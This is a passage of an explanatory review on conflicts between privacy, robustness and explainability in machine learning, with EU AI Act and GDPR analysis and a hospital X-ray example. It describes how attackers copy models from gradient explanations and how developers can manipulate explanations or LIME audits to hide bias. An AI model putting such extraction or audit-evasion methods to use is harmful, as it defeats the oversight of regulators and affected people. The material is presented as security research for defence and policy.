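A single gradient explanation reveals all the weights of a linear model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended the attack to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space. Between boundaries the network is exactly linear and its gradient stays the same. The attack uses the jumps:

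1. Choose a random line through the input space.
2. Request gradients along the line, halving the interval each time, until two very close points have different gradients.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. The result is the weights of the neuron that switched, apart from their sign.
4. Repeat this for every neuron, and use the network's ordinary outputs to find the signs.

With gradients, the number of queries needed for a network of h neurons grows with h × log h, regardless of the number of inputs. Without gradients, it must grow at least as fast as h times the number of inputs. The proof requires that no neuron's weights be a combination of the others'.

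For larger networks, the researchers trained one copy to match the original's outputs and gradients and another to match only its outputs, and compared the two.

| Network copied | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | 1 | 784 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 100 | 10,000 |

The paper rounds the first saving to a factor of 1,000. For two larger CIFAR-10 networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Gradients helped more when the attacker had no real images and sent random noise. A copy of the small MNIST convolutional network reached 84% accuracy with ten gradient queries of this kind, compared with 71% with 10,000 output queries.

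SmoothGrad maps resisted the simple membership attack but were as useful as plain gradients for copying the model, so an explanation method can protect the training data without protecting the model.

Counterfactuals also help attackers copy a model, because each one is a point just across the decision boundary. Oksuz and colleagues report that one attack used 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of cases in census data. Another attack recovered decision trees exactly. Once attackers have a good copy, they can compute its gradients and run white-box attacks on it without querying the original service again.

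### Explanations that hide what a model does

Attackers can also target explanations. The same jumps in the gradient that help someone copy a network let an attacker change an explanation while leaving the answer almost unchanged. Suppose a model's score is the larger of two inputs, which a small ReLU network can compute. At (0.501, 0.500) the gradient is (1, 0), so the saliency map gives all the credit to the first input. At (0.500, 0.501) it gives all the credit to the second, although the score is still 0.501.

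A dishonest developer can build a model that hides its use of a sensitive attribute from gradient-based explanations. Adding 0.001 × sin(1,000 × x) to a score changes the score by at most 0.001, but can change its gradient with respect to x by as much as 1. That could be enough to cancel the gradient that would reveal the attribute's influence. Integrated gradients would largely average out the added term over a long enough path, so comparing several explanation methods can help expose the deception.

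LIME is vulnerable in a different way, because some of the altered records it sends to the model may be implausible, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Shokri, Strobel and Zick cite work by Slack and co-workers showing that a model's owner can recognise such queries and make a biased model look fair in an audit. For example, a bank could apply a discriminatory rule to realistic applications and a neutral one to everything else. LIME would then describe mostly the neutral rule. An auditor can catch this by examining the bank's decisions on real applications, where the discriminatory rule operates.

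### Does secrecy protect a model?

Publishing a model's design and training data helps attackers build a more accurate substitute. In copying experiments by Milli and colleagues, access to gradients reduced the number of queries tenfold when a VGG11 network copied a ResNet-18, but helped very little when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11. Knowing the right design can therefore reduce the number of queries an attacker needs.

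Keeping these details secret does not prevent the attacks, however, because adversarial examples made against a substitute model often fool the original too. Attackers can also guess some of the missing details. Song and colleagues found that an approximate value of r was enough for membership inference on robust face classifiers. The attacks worked best at 9/255 or 10/255, although the developers had trained the networks with 8/255.

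Releasing a model's parameters gives attackers much more than describing its design does. It exposes weaknesses that the model does not share with any substitute model, and it lets attackers practise without being detected or blocked. In the UK government's tests, experts broke open-weight language models much more easily than closed ones. Publishing personal training data would defeat the purpose of private training, but a developer can still describe where the data came from and which people it covers.

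Openness also helps defenders. Outsiders could find the rounding error in Opacus because they could study how the software worked. A developer who publishes the design, training settings and test results takes some risk, but keeping them secret would give weak protection and make such errors harder to find.

### What a private model's explanations still reveal

An explanation computed only from a differentially private model and the input being explained carries the model's privacy guarantee for the training data, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. Oksuz and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not prevent an attacker from making a functional copy of the model. Differential privacy protects individual records, not the model as a whole.

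It also does not protect the person whose case the model explains. Suppose a linear credit model adds 0.5 points for every $1,000 of income, and the average income is $50,000. A common type of explanation, the Shapley value, measures how many points a feature adds compared with its average value. If a customer's report lists 10 points for income, the customer's income must be $50,000 + (10 / 0.5) × $1,000 = $70,000. Anyone who obtains the report and knows the model can calculate this, even if the customer was never in the training data.

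For more complex models, attackers can learn how explanations relate to inputs by requesting explanations of records they already know. Oksuz and colleagues describe how Luo and co-workers used this method to reconstruct customers' inputs from Shapley reports on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Other researchers inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model did not receive that attribute, because other features were correlated with it. Ferry and colleagues describe attacks that use image maps to reconstruct the pictures people submitted.

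### Adding noise to explanations

Some explanation methods need a second dataset. LIME-style methods may fit a simple model to real records near the case in question, and a private main model does not protect those records. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, designed a method that does. For a person's record z, it looks for the list of feature weights φ that minimises

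average over the records x of α(distance from x to z) × (φ·(x − z) − f(x))².

Here f(x) is the main model's output, and α gives nearby records more weight. The method uses gradient descent and adds Gaussian noise at every step, much as DP-SGD does. The researchers restrict α so that replacing any of the m records changes the average gradient by at most a constant divided by m. This bound determines how much noise to add.

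Ignoring logarithmic factors, Patel and colleagues' limit on the extra error is proportional to √n / (m × ε), where n is the number of features and m is the number of records. The limit doubles if ε is halved or the number of features quadruples, and it halves if the number of records doubles. Useful private explanations are therefore easiest to produce for large datasets with few features. They also found that stronger privacy in the main model made the explanations worse.

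The noise makes explanations vary between runs. Suppose the true weights of income and debt are 0.30 and 0.28, and each released weight contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Debt would then appear more important than income in about 39% of runs. A customer who asked twice might get two different main reasons for the same decision.

Repeated requests also help attackers, because averaging 100 independent versions of an explanation makes the noise ten times smaller, so each new explanation must use up some of the privacy budget. Patel and colleagues use less of it by reusing an earlier explanation for a very similar case, or by starting the search for a new explanation from an earlier one. Once the budget runs out, their system builds new explanations only from those it has already released, which needs no more privacy budget. Reusing a stored explanation also prevents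 contradictory replies to the same customer. The privacy guarantee covers the records used to fit the explanation, not the customer's own record z.

Simpler changes can reduce particular leaks, but they offer no formal guarantee. Oksuz and colleagues report that *DeepLeak* (2026) reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% by clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. But when another group slightly perturbed explanations to stop attackers from copying the model, the copies' accuracy changed by at most 0.65 percentage points. Developers need to test a defence against the specific attack they want to stop.

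### Who should see which explanation

A developer can also limit who receives detailed explanations. A bank might give a rejected applicant the main reasons and one counterfactual, while giving an auditor bound by confidentiality the gradients, parameters and training records. This keeps the most revealing information from the public but still lets auditors use it to check the model.

Copying and membership inference remain possible even when explanations are withheld from the public. Anyone who can query a model can run a LIME-style method on it, or train a substitute and compute the substitute's gradients. Query limits make these attacks harder, but an attacker can spread requests over many accounts, and an attack that needs only a few queries may look like normal use.

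Stored explanations need protection too, because an old report can reveal a customer's income long after the decision. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encrypting reports, limiting how long they are kept, and logging who reads them. They also recommend restricting auditors' privileges, since an auditor with full access could leak data. But an auditor who sees only the explanations a developer supplies can be deceived, because they cannot rule out manipulated gradients or a separate rule for test queries. Access to the model's parameters and real records lets an auditor check for both.

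## What do responsible AI principles and laws require when these aims conflict?

The main principles and laws on responsible AI require privacy, robustness and transparency, but none ranks the three. They mostly leave developers to balance them and justify their choice. The EU's AI Act makes this a legal duty for high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest, but it sets no value for ε, no limit r on adversarial changes and no minimum standard for explanations.

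### Principles without a ranking

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. One principle covers human rights, including privacy, another covers transparency and explainability, and a third covers robustness, security and safety. They are not legally binding. The OECD presents them as complementary parts of a whole but gives no rule for cases where meeting one makes another harder to meet. Under the transparency principle, which is the most flexible, developers should explain the factors behind an output where this is feasible and useful, which leaves room to withhold details that would expose personal data.

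Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles also date from 2019. In the summary that Sanderson and colleagues reproduce, privacy and security, reliability and safety, and transparency and explainability are separate principles of equal standing. Another principle, contestability, gives people a timely way to challenge a system that significantly affects them, which is hard to do without an explanation. The principles are voluntary. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing laws instead of the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that it had proposed in 2024.

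NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), also voluntary, deals with conflicts more openly. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including security and resilience, privacy, explainability, and accountability and transparency. NIST warns that working on them one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, and that trade-offs are common. For example, privacy can conflict with interpretability, and privacy methods can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. NIST leaves the decision to organisations, but expects them to make it in context and be able to justify it openly.

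In NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues take the firmer position that nobody can maximise all these qualities in one system, so organisations have to choose priorities for each use. They also treat the full extent of the trade-offs as an open research problem.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the current text. The strictest rules apply to two kinds of high-risk system. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

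| Article | Main requirement | High-risk systems covered | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and checked for bias | Both kinds | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 13 | Enough transparency for users to interpret the output, with instructions that state the tested accuracy and robustness | Both kinds | The same |
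| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Both kinds | The same |
| 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | Annex III only, without critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The start date for Article 86 is unclear. The article is outside the postponed chapter, but it depends on the classification of Annex III systems as high-risk, and that classification does not apply until December 2027. A rejected loan applicant who demanded an explanation under Article 86 today would have an uncertain claim.

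Article 15 of the AI Act covers most of the attacks in this field. It requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, a term that would naturally include membership inference. Developers therefore cannot treat privacy as a matter for data protection law alone, because the AI Act covers it alongside robustness.

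When requirements conflict, Article 9, on risk management, requires developers to consider how they interact and to aim for "an appropriate balance" in meeting them. Developers must also ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. A developer who finds that privacy-preserving training lowers accuracy for one group cannot simply record the loss and then set a threshold that the model already passes.

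Technical standards would spell out these duties in more detail, but most do not exist yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has come out. Developers who follow an official standard are presumed to comply. Until there is one for robustness, they have to judge for themselves which attacks and which perturbation radius r a regulator would accept. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, cite the delayed standards as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected.

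The Act does settle one conflict between privacy and fairness in some detail. Under what is now Article 4a, a developer may exceptionally use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. The developer must not let any other party access the sensitive data, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. These conditions protect people but make audits harder. An outside auditor may be unable to see the group labels, and if the developer retrains the model with fresh noise, the gap between groups may change after the labels have been deleted.

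### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, also combines the three aims. It requires organisations to handle personal data transparently, collect no more than they need and keep their systems secure and resilient. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires them to build suitable safeguards into a system from the start, considering the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. Differential privacy is one possible safeguard, but the GDPR does not require it or mention ε.

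Private training could also affect whether the GDPR applies to the finished model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The board lists resistance to membership inference among the evidence that regulators should examine. A small ε would support a claim of anonymity. An ε of 8 is not enough by itself, so the developer would also need test results showing that the model resists strong attacks.

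Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to these decisions can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In 2025, it ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a company must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

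### A hospital with a private X-ray classifier

Suppose a company trains a classifier with DP-SGD on chest X-rays from several hospitals, and one of the hospitals uses it to help radiologists find pneumonia and tuberculosis. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and has most of the duties. The hospital is the deployer and must follow the company's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and report serious incidents. If the hospital had developed the classifier and used it under its own name, it would also be the provider.

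Diagnostic software of this kind normally counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, which makes it high-risk. EU lawmakers considered moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the requirements do not apply directly. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, they decided against it, so the duties will apply from August 2028 alongside medical device law. The details may still change, because the European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where medical device law already gives equal protection, to limit duplicate requirements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems already on the market also have a grace period, whose scope the amendment clarified.

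Patients would not have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, because Annex III does not list ordinary X-ray classifiers. They would have that right if the hospital used the classifier for emergency triage, which is on the list. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions would not normally apply either, since a radiologist makes the diagnosis. After the SCHUFA ruling, a patient might argue that the rules do apply if the radiologists almost always accepted the classifier's answer.

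Private training helps with some of the remaining duties and makes others harder:

| Duty | Effect of private training | What to measure and document |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the people in the training data (GDPR, Articles 25 and 32) | Helps, if ε is small enough | ε and δ per patient, the software version, results of membership inference attacks |
| Resist poisoning (AI Act, Article 15) | Helps a little, against a few bad records | Sources of the X-rays, tests with planted records |
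| Resist adversarial examples (Article 15) | Depends on the clipping limit and learning rate | Accuracy under attack at a stated r, including an attack without gradients |
| Be accurate for all groups of patients (Articles 10, 13 and 15) | Often makes this harder for small groups | Accuracy by disease, age, sex, ethnicity and type of scanner, with the number of patients in each |
| Let radiologists interpret and override the output (Articles 13 and 14) | May make this harder | Faithfulness of the maps to the private model, and whether they help radiologists notice errors |

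The ε in the first row is per patient because a guarantee for each X-ray is weaker for patients who have several in the training data. Private training does not exempt the company or the hospital from telling patients how it used their data. Differential privacy limits what outsiders can infer from the model, but the hospital can still keep a list of the patients whose X-rays it supplied.

The duty to support interpretation does not require attribution maps. If a private model's maps are unfaithful, leaving them out may be safer than showing them. The hospital needs to know whether the maps are faithful to the model it uses. Manna and Sett's X-ray experiment did not test this.

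Some of these measurements require other models for comparison. The company would have to train at least one ordinary version on the same X-rays to measure how much performance is lost to private training, and a second with a different random start to see how much results vary between training runs. The ordinary versions have no privacy guarantee, so the company should keep them internal. The hospital can run its own accuracy tests, but the results are less precise for small groups of patients. If the classifier detects tuberculosis in 90% of 50 patients who have it, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, compared with under 3 for 500 patients.

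Suppose the tests show that the classifier finds 89% of pneumonia cases at ε = 2 and 92% at ε = 8, and that the hospital sees 500 cases a year. With the stronger privacy guarantee, ε = 2, the classifier would miss 15 more cases a year, though radiologists might catch some of them. The stronger guarantee also limits how confident an attacker who starts from even odds can become that a particular X-ray was in the training data, lowering the maximum from over 99.9% to 88%. The missed cases affect future patients, while the privacy risk falls on past ones, and Article 9 gives no rule for weighing the two. The company could narrow the choice by running strong membership inference attacks on the ε = 8 version. If they barely beat guessing, the practical benefit of ε = 2 is probably small today, although a better attack could change that.

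### Deliberate trade-offs and partial disclosure

Sanderson and colleagues warn that developers may settle such conflicts haphazardly, by letting one principle override another. They want developers to weigh the risks and benefits of each option instead, and they compiled ten interactions between principles to make developers aware of the choices. Four pair accuracy with robustness, fairness, privacy or explainability. Three pair fairness with robustness, privacy or transparency. The other three are privacy with robustness, transparency with explainability, and transparency with both privacy and robustness.

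Not all ten are conflicts, and some depend on circumstances. Training for robustness can raise accuracy when there are few training examples, because it reduces overfitting, but tends to lower it when there are many. Federated learning may reduce accuracy if the participants' data differ, or increase it if training time is short, since many computers can process more data in that time. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers of medical systems may have to restrict use to one ethnic group when they lack good data on others. This keeps the system reliable but makes it less fair.

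The entry on privacy and robustness is too favourable. It cites work by Lecuyer's and Phan's groups to present the two as compatible, but leaves out the experiments in which private training weakened robustness or adversarial training increased leakage. Lecuyer's method applies differential privacy to pixels, so it does not show that protecting patients' records makes a model robust.

Their advice on transparency is more useful. Full disclosure can help attackers, but secrecy is a weak defence, so they suggest giving trusted parties partial access, with more detail for the more trusted. The AI Act already works somewhat like this. Regulators can obtain the technical documentation under a duty of confidentiality, while the hospital gets instructions and test results. A patient who cannot see the training data must then rely on the regulator's competence. Partial disclosure also does not settle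 how much accuracy to give up for privacy, since even full disclosure would leave that choice open.

### Testing every aim

Cresswell argues that researchers usually improve one or two aims and overlook the damage to others. The paper covers five aims: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, which means measuring how unsure a model is. Cresswell claims to cover how each aim can harm every other, which makes 20 cases, but the paper describes only 19. The missing case is a fairness method making explanations worse.

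Uncertainty is a useful addition to the hospital case. A radiologist may be better served by a short list of possible diagnoses than by a single label. Conformal prediction produces such lists:

1. Take 1,000 X-rays with known diagnoses that the company did not use for training.
2. For each, calculate how badly the correct label fits the model's output, for example as one minus its score.
3. Choose a threshold that about 90% of these values stay below.
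4. For a new X-ray, list every label whose value is below the threshold.

The list will contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average, if the new patients resemble those in the sample. This also works with a private model, but clipping makes the model's scores a poorer guide to its accuracy, so the lists get longer. The privacy guarantee for the training data does not cover the 1,000 patients, and adding noise to protect them makes the lists longer still. An attacker who alters the X-ray breaks the assumption behind the 90% figure. Training the model to resist such attacks tends to lengthen the lists even for unaltered images.

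Cresswell gives developers six steps. Before building anything, they should rank the aims with the people affected and choose a metric and, where possible, an automated test for each aim. They should then look up known interactions between the aims and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. After every change, they should measure its effect on all the aims and use the original ranking to settle any conflict. The order matters because a developer who ranks the aims after seeing the results can justify almost any model.

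The steps fit Article 9 well, and the experiments on private training support the demand for broad testing. Accuracy on unaltered photos was a poor guide to which of Bu and Zhang's private models would collapse under attack. The evidence that conflicts are widespread is weaker, because Cresswell deliberately looked for harm and left out cases where one aim helps another. One example of harm for each pair of aims shows that harm can happen, but not that it is common, large or hard to avoid.

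### A causal account of the conflicts

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that trade-offs between these aims arise because each demands a different kind of invariance, meaning that a model's behaviour should stay stable when something specific changes, and these demands are incompatible. For privacy, the change is adding or removing one person's record. For robustness, it is a change of environment, such as a different hospital. For fairness, it is a change in a protected attribute, such as age. Explainability needs a model that responds predictably to relevant changes and ignores irrelevant ones.

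They propose causal models as a remedy. A causal graph shows which factors affect which others, so a developer can block unwanted influences and keep legitimate ones. Their example is a simulated system that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects the prediction legitimately through laboratory results and unfairly through the type of insurance. The data also contain patterns specific to each hospital, such as how it logs measurements, that predict the outcome only at that hospital.

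Binkyte and colleagues compared several methods on this task. A general fairness penalty weakened both routes from age to the prediction, which greatly reduced accuracy. Adding noise to every input also lowered accuracy, and an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance type from related information. The model built from the causal graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. But a method with only partial causal knowledge, trained on data from several hospitals, did better than that model at a hospital that was not in either one's training data.

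The test favours the causal method because the researchers generated the data from the same graph they gave the method. They describe the simulation as a stylised proof of concept and accept that a wrong graph could lead a developer to block the wrong influences. The simulation also provides little evidence about DP-SGD or adversarial examples, because its privacy test involved guessing a patient's insurance, not membership in the training data, and its robustness test used a new hospital instead of an attacker. An X-ray consists of pixels and has no ready-made list of causes. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, makes it harder to intervene on one concept at a time.

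Binkyte and colleagues' account is a good way to state what each aim requires, but it does not prove that privacy and robustness must conflict. A classifier that labels every X-ray normal is perfectly private, and no change to an image can alter its output. The two demands are therefore compatible, and the difficulty is meeting both while still detecting disease. The analysis mostly pairs each aim with accuracy and has no separate section on privacy against robustness.

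### Are the trade-offs necessary?

Bu and Zhang's results suggest that in some cases researchers chose poor settings and mistook the resulting conflict for an unavoidable one. At the same ε, one of their private models failed on almost every attacked photo and another got most of them right, with only the clipping limit and learning rate changed. Other apparent conflicts also shrank when researchers changed the method. Wu and colleagues greatly raised certified accuracy by training on noisy copies of the training examples, and Song and colleagues removed the extra privacy leak that adversarial training caused on pictures of clothes.

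A trade-off is necessary only if no model can improve on one aim without losing on another. Comparing two models cannot establish this, because a third might beat both. Researchers need either a proof or a thorough search. In Bu and Zhang's search, the robust settings still lowered accuracy on unaltered photos, and the best private model did worse under attack than an ordinary one with adversarial training. Better methods may close that gap, but nobody has shown that they can.

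Some conflicts follow from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose only one patient in the training data has a certain rare sign of disease, and a model trained without that patient has a 1% chance of learning to recognise it. Leaving δ aside, including the patient can raise this chance to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, however well the developer tunes the training. The same limit applies to a single poisoned record, because the definition does not distinguish genuine records from malicious ones. The limit loosens quickly as more patients have the sign. With five, the chance can rise by a factor of up to 148, so the definition no longer prevents the model from learning the sign, although clipping and noise may still do so in practice.

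Unequal accuracy is an intermediate case. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could not close the accuracy gap between common and rare digits by adjusting clipping and noise. This is better evidence of a real trade-off than a comparison without tuning, but it covers only one task and one method. Yaghini and colleagues' training method can keep gaps between groups below a chosen limit.

The poor-tuning view is therefore strongest for adversarial robustness, where no one has proved that a conflict with privacy is unavoidable, and weakest for rare cases. Regulators applying Article 9 should require a company that blames privacy for a weak X-ray classifier to show which clipping limits, learning rates and training methods it tried at the same ε, and how each version performed on every aim. The company should run most of that search on public images to preserve the privacy budget.
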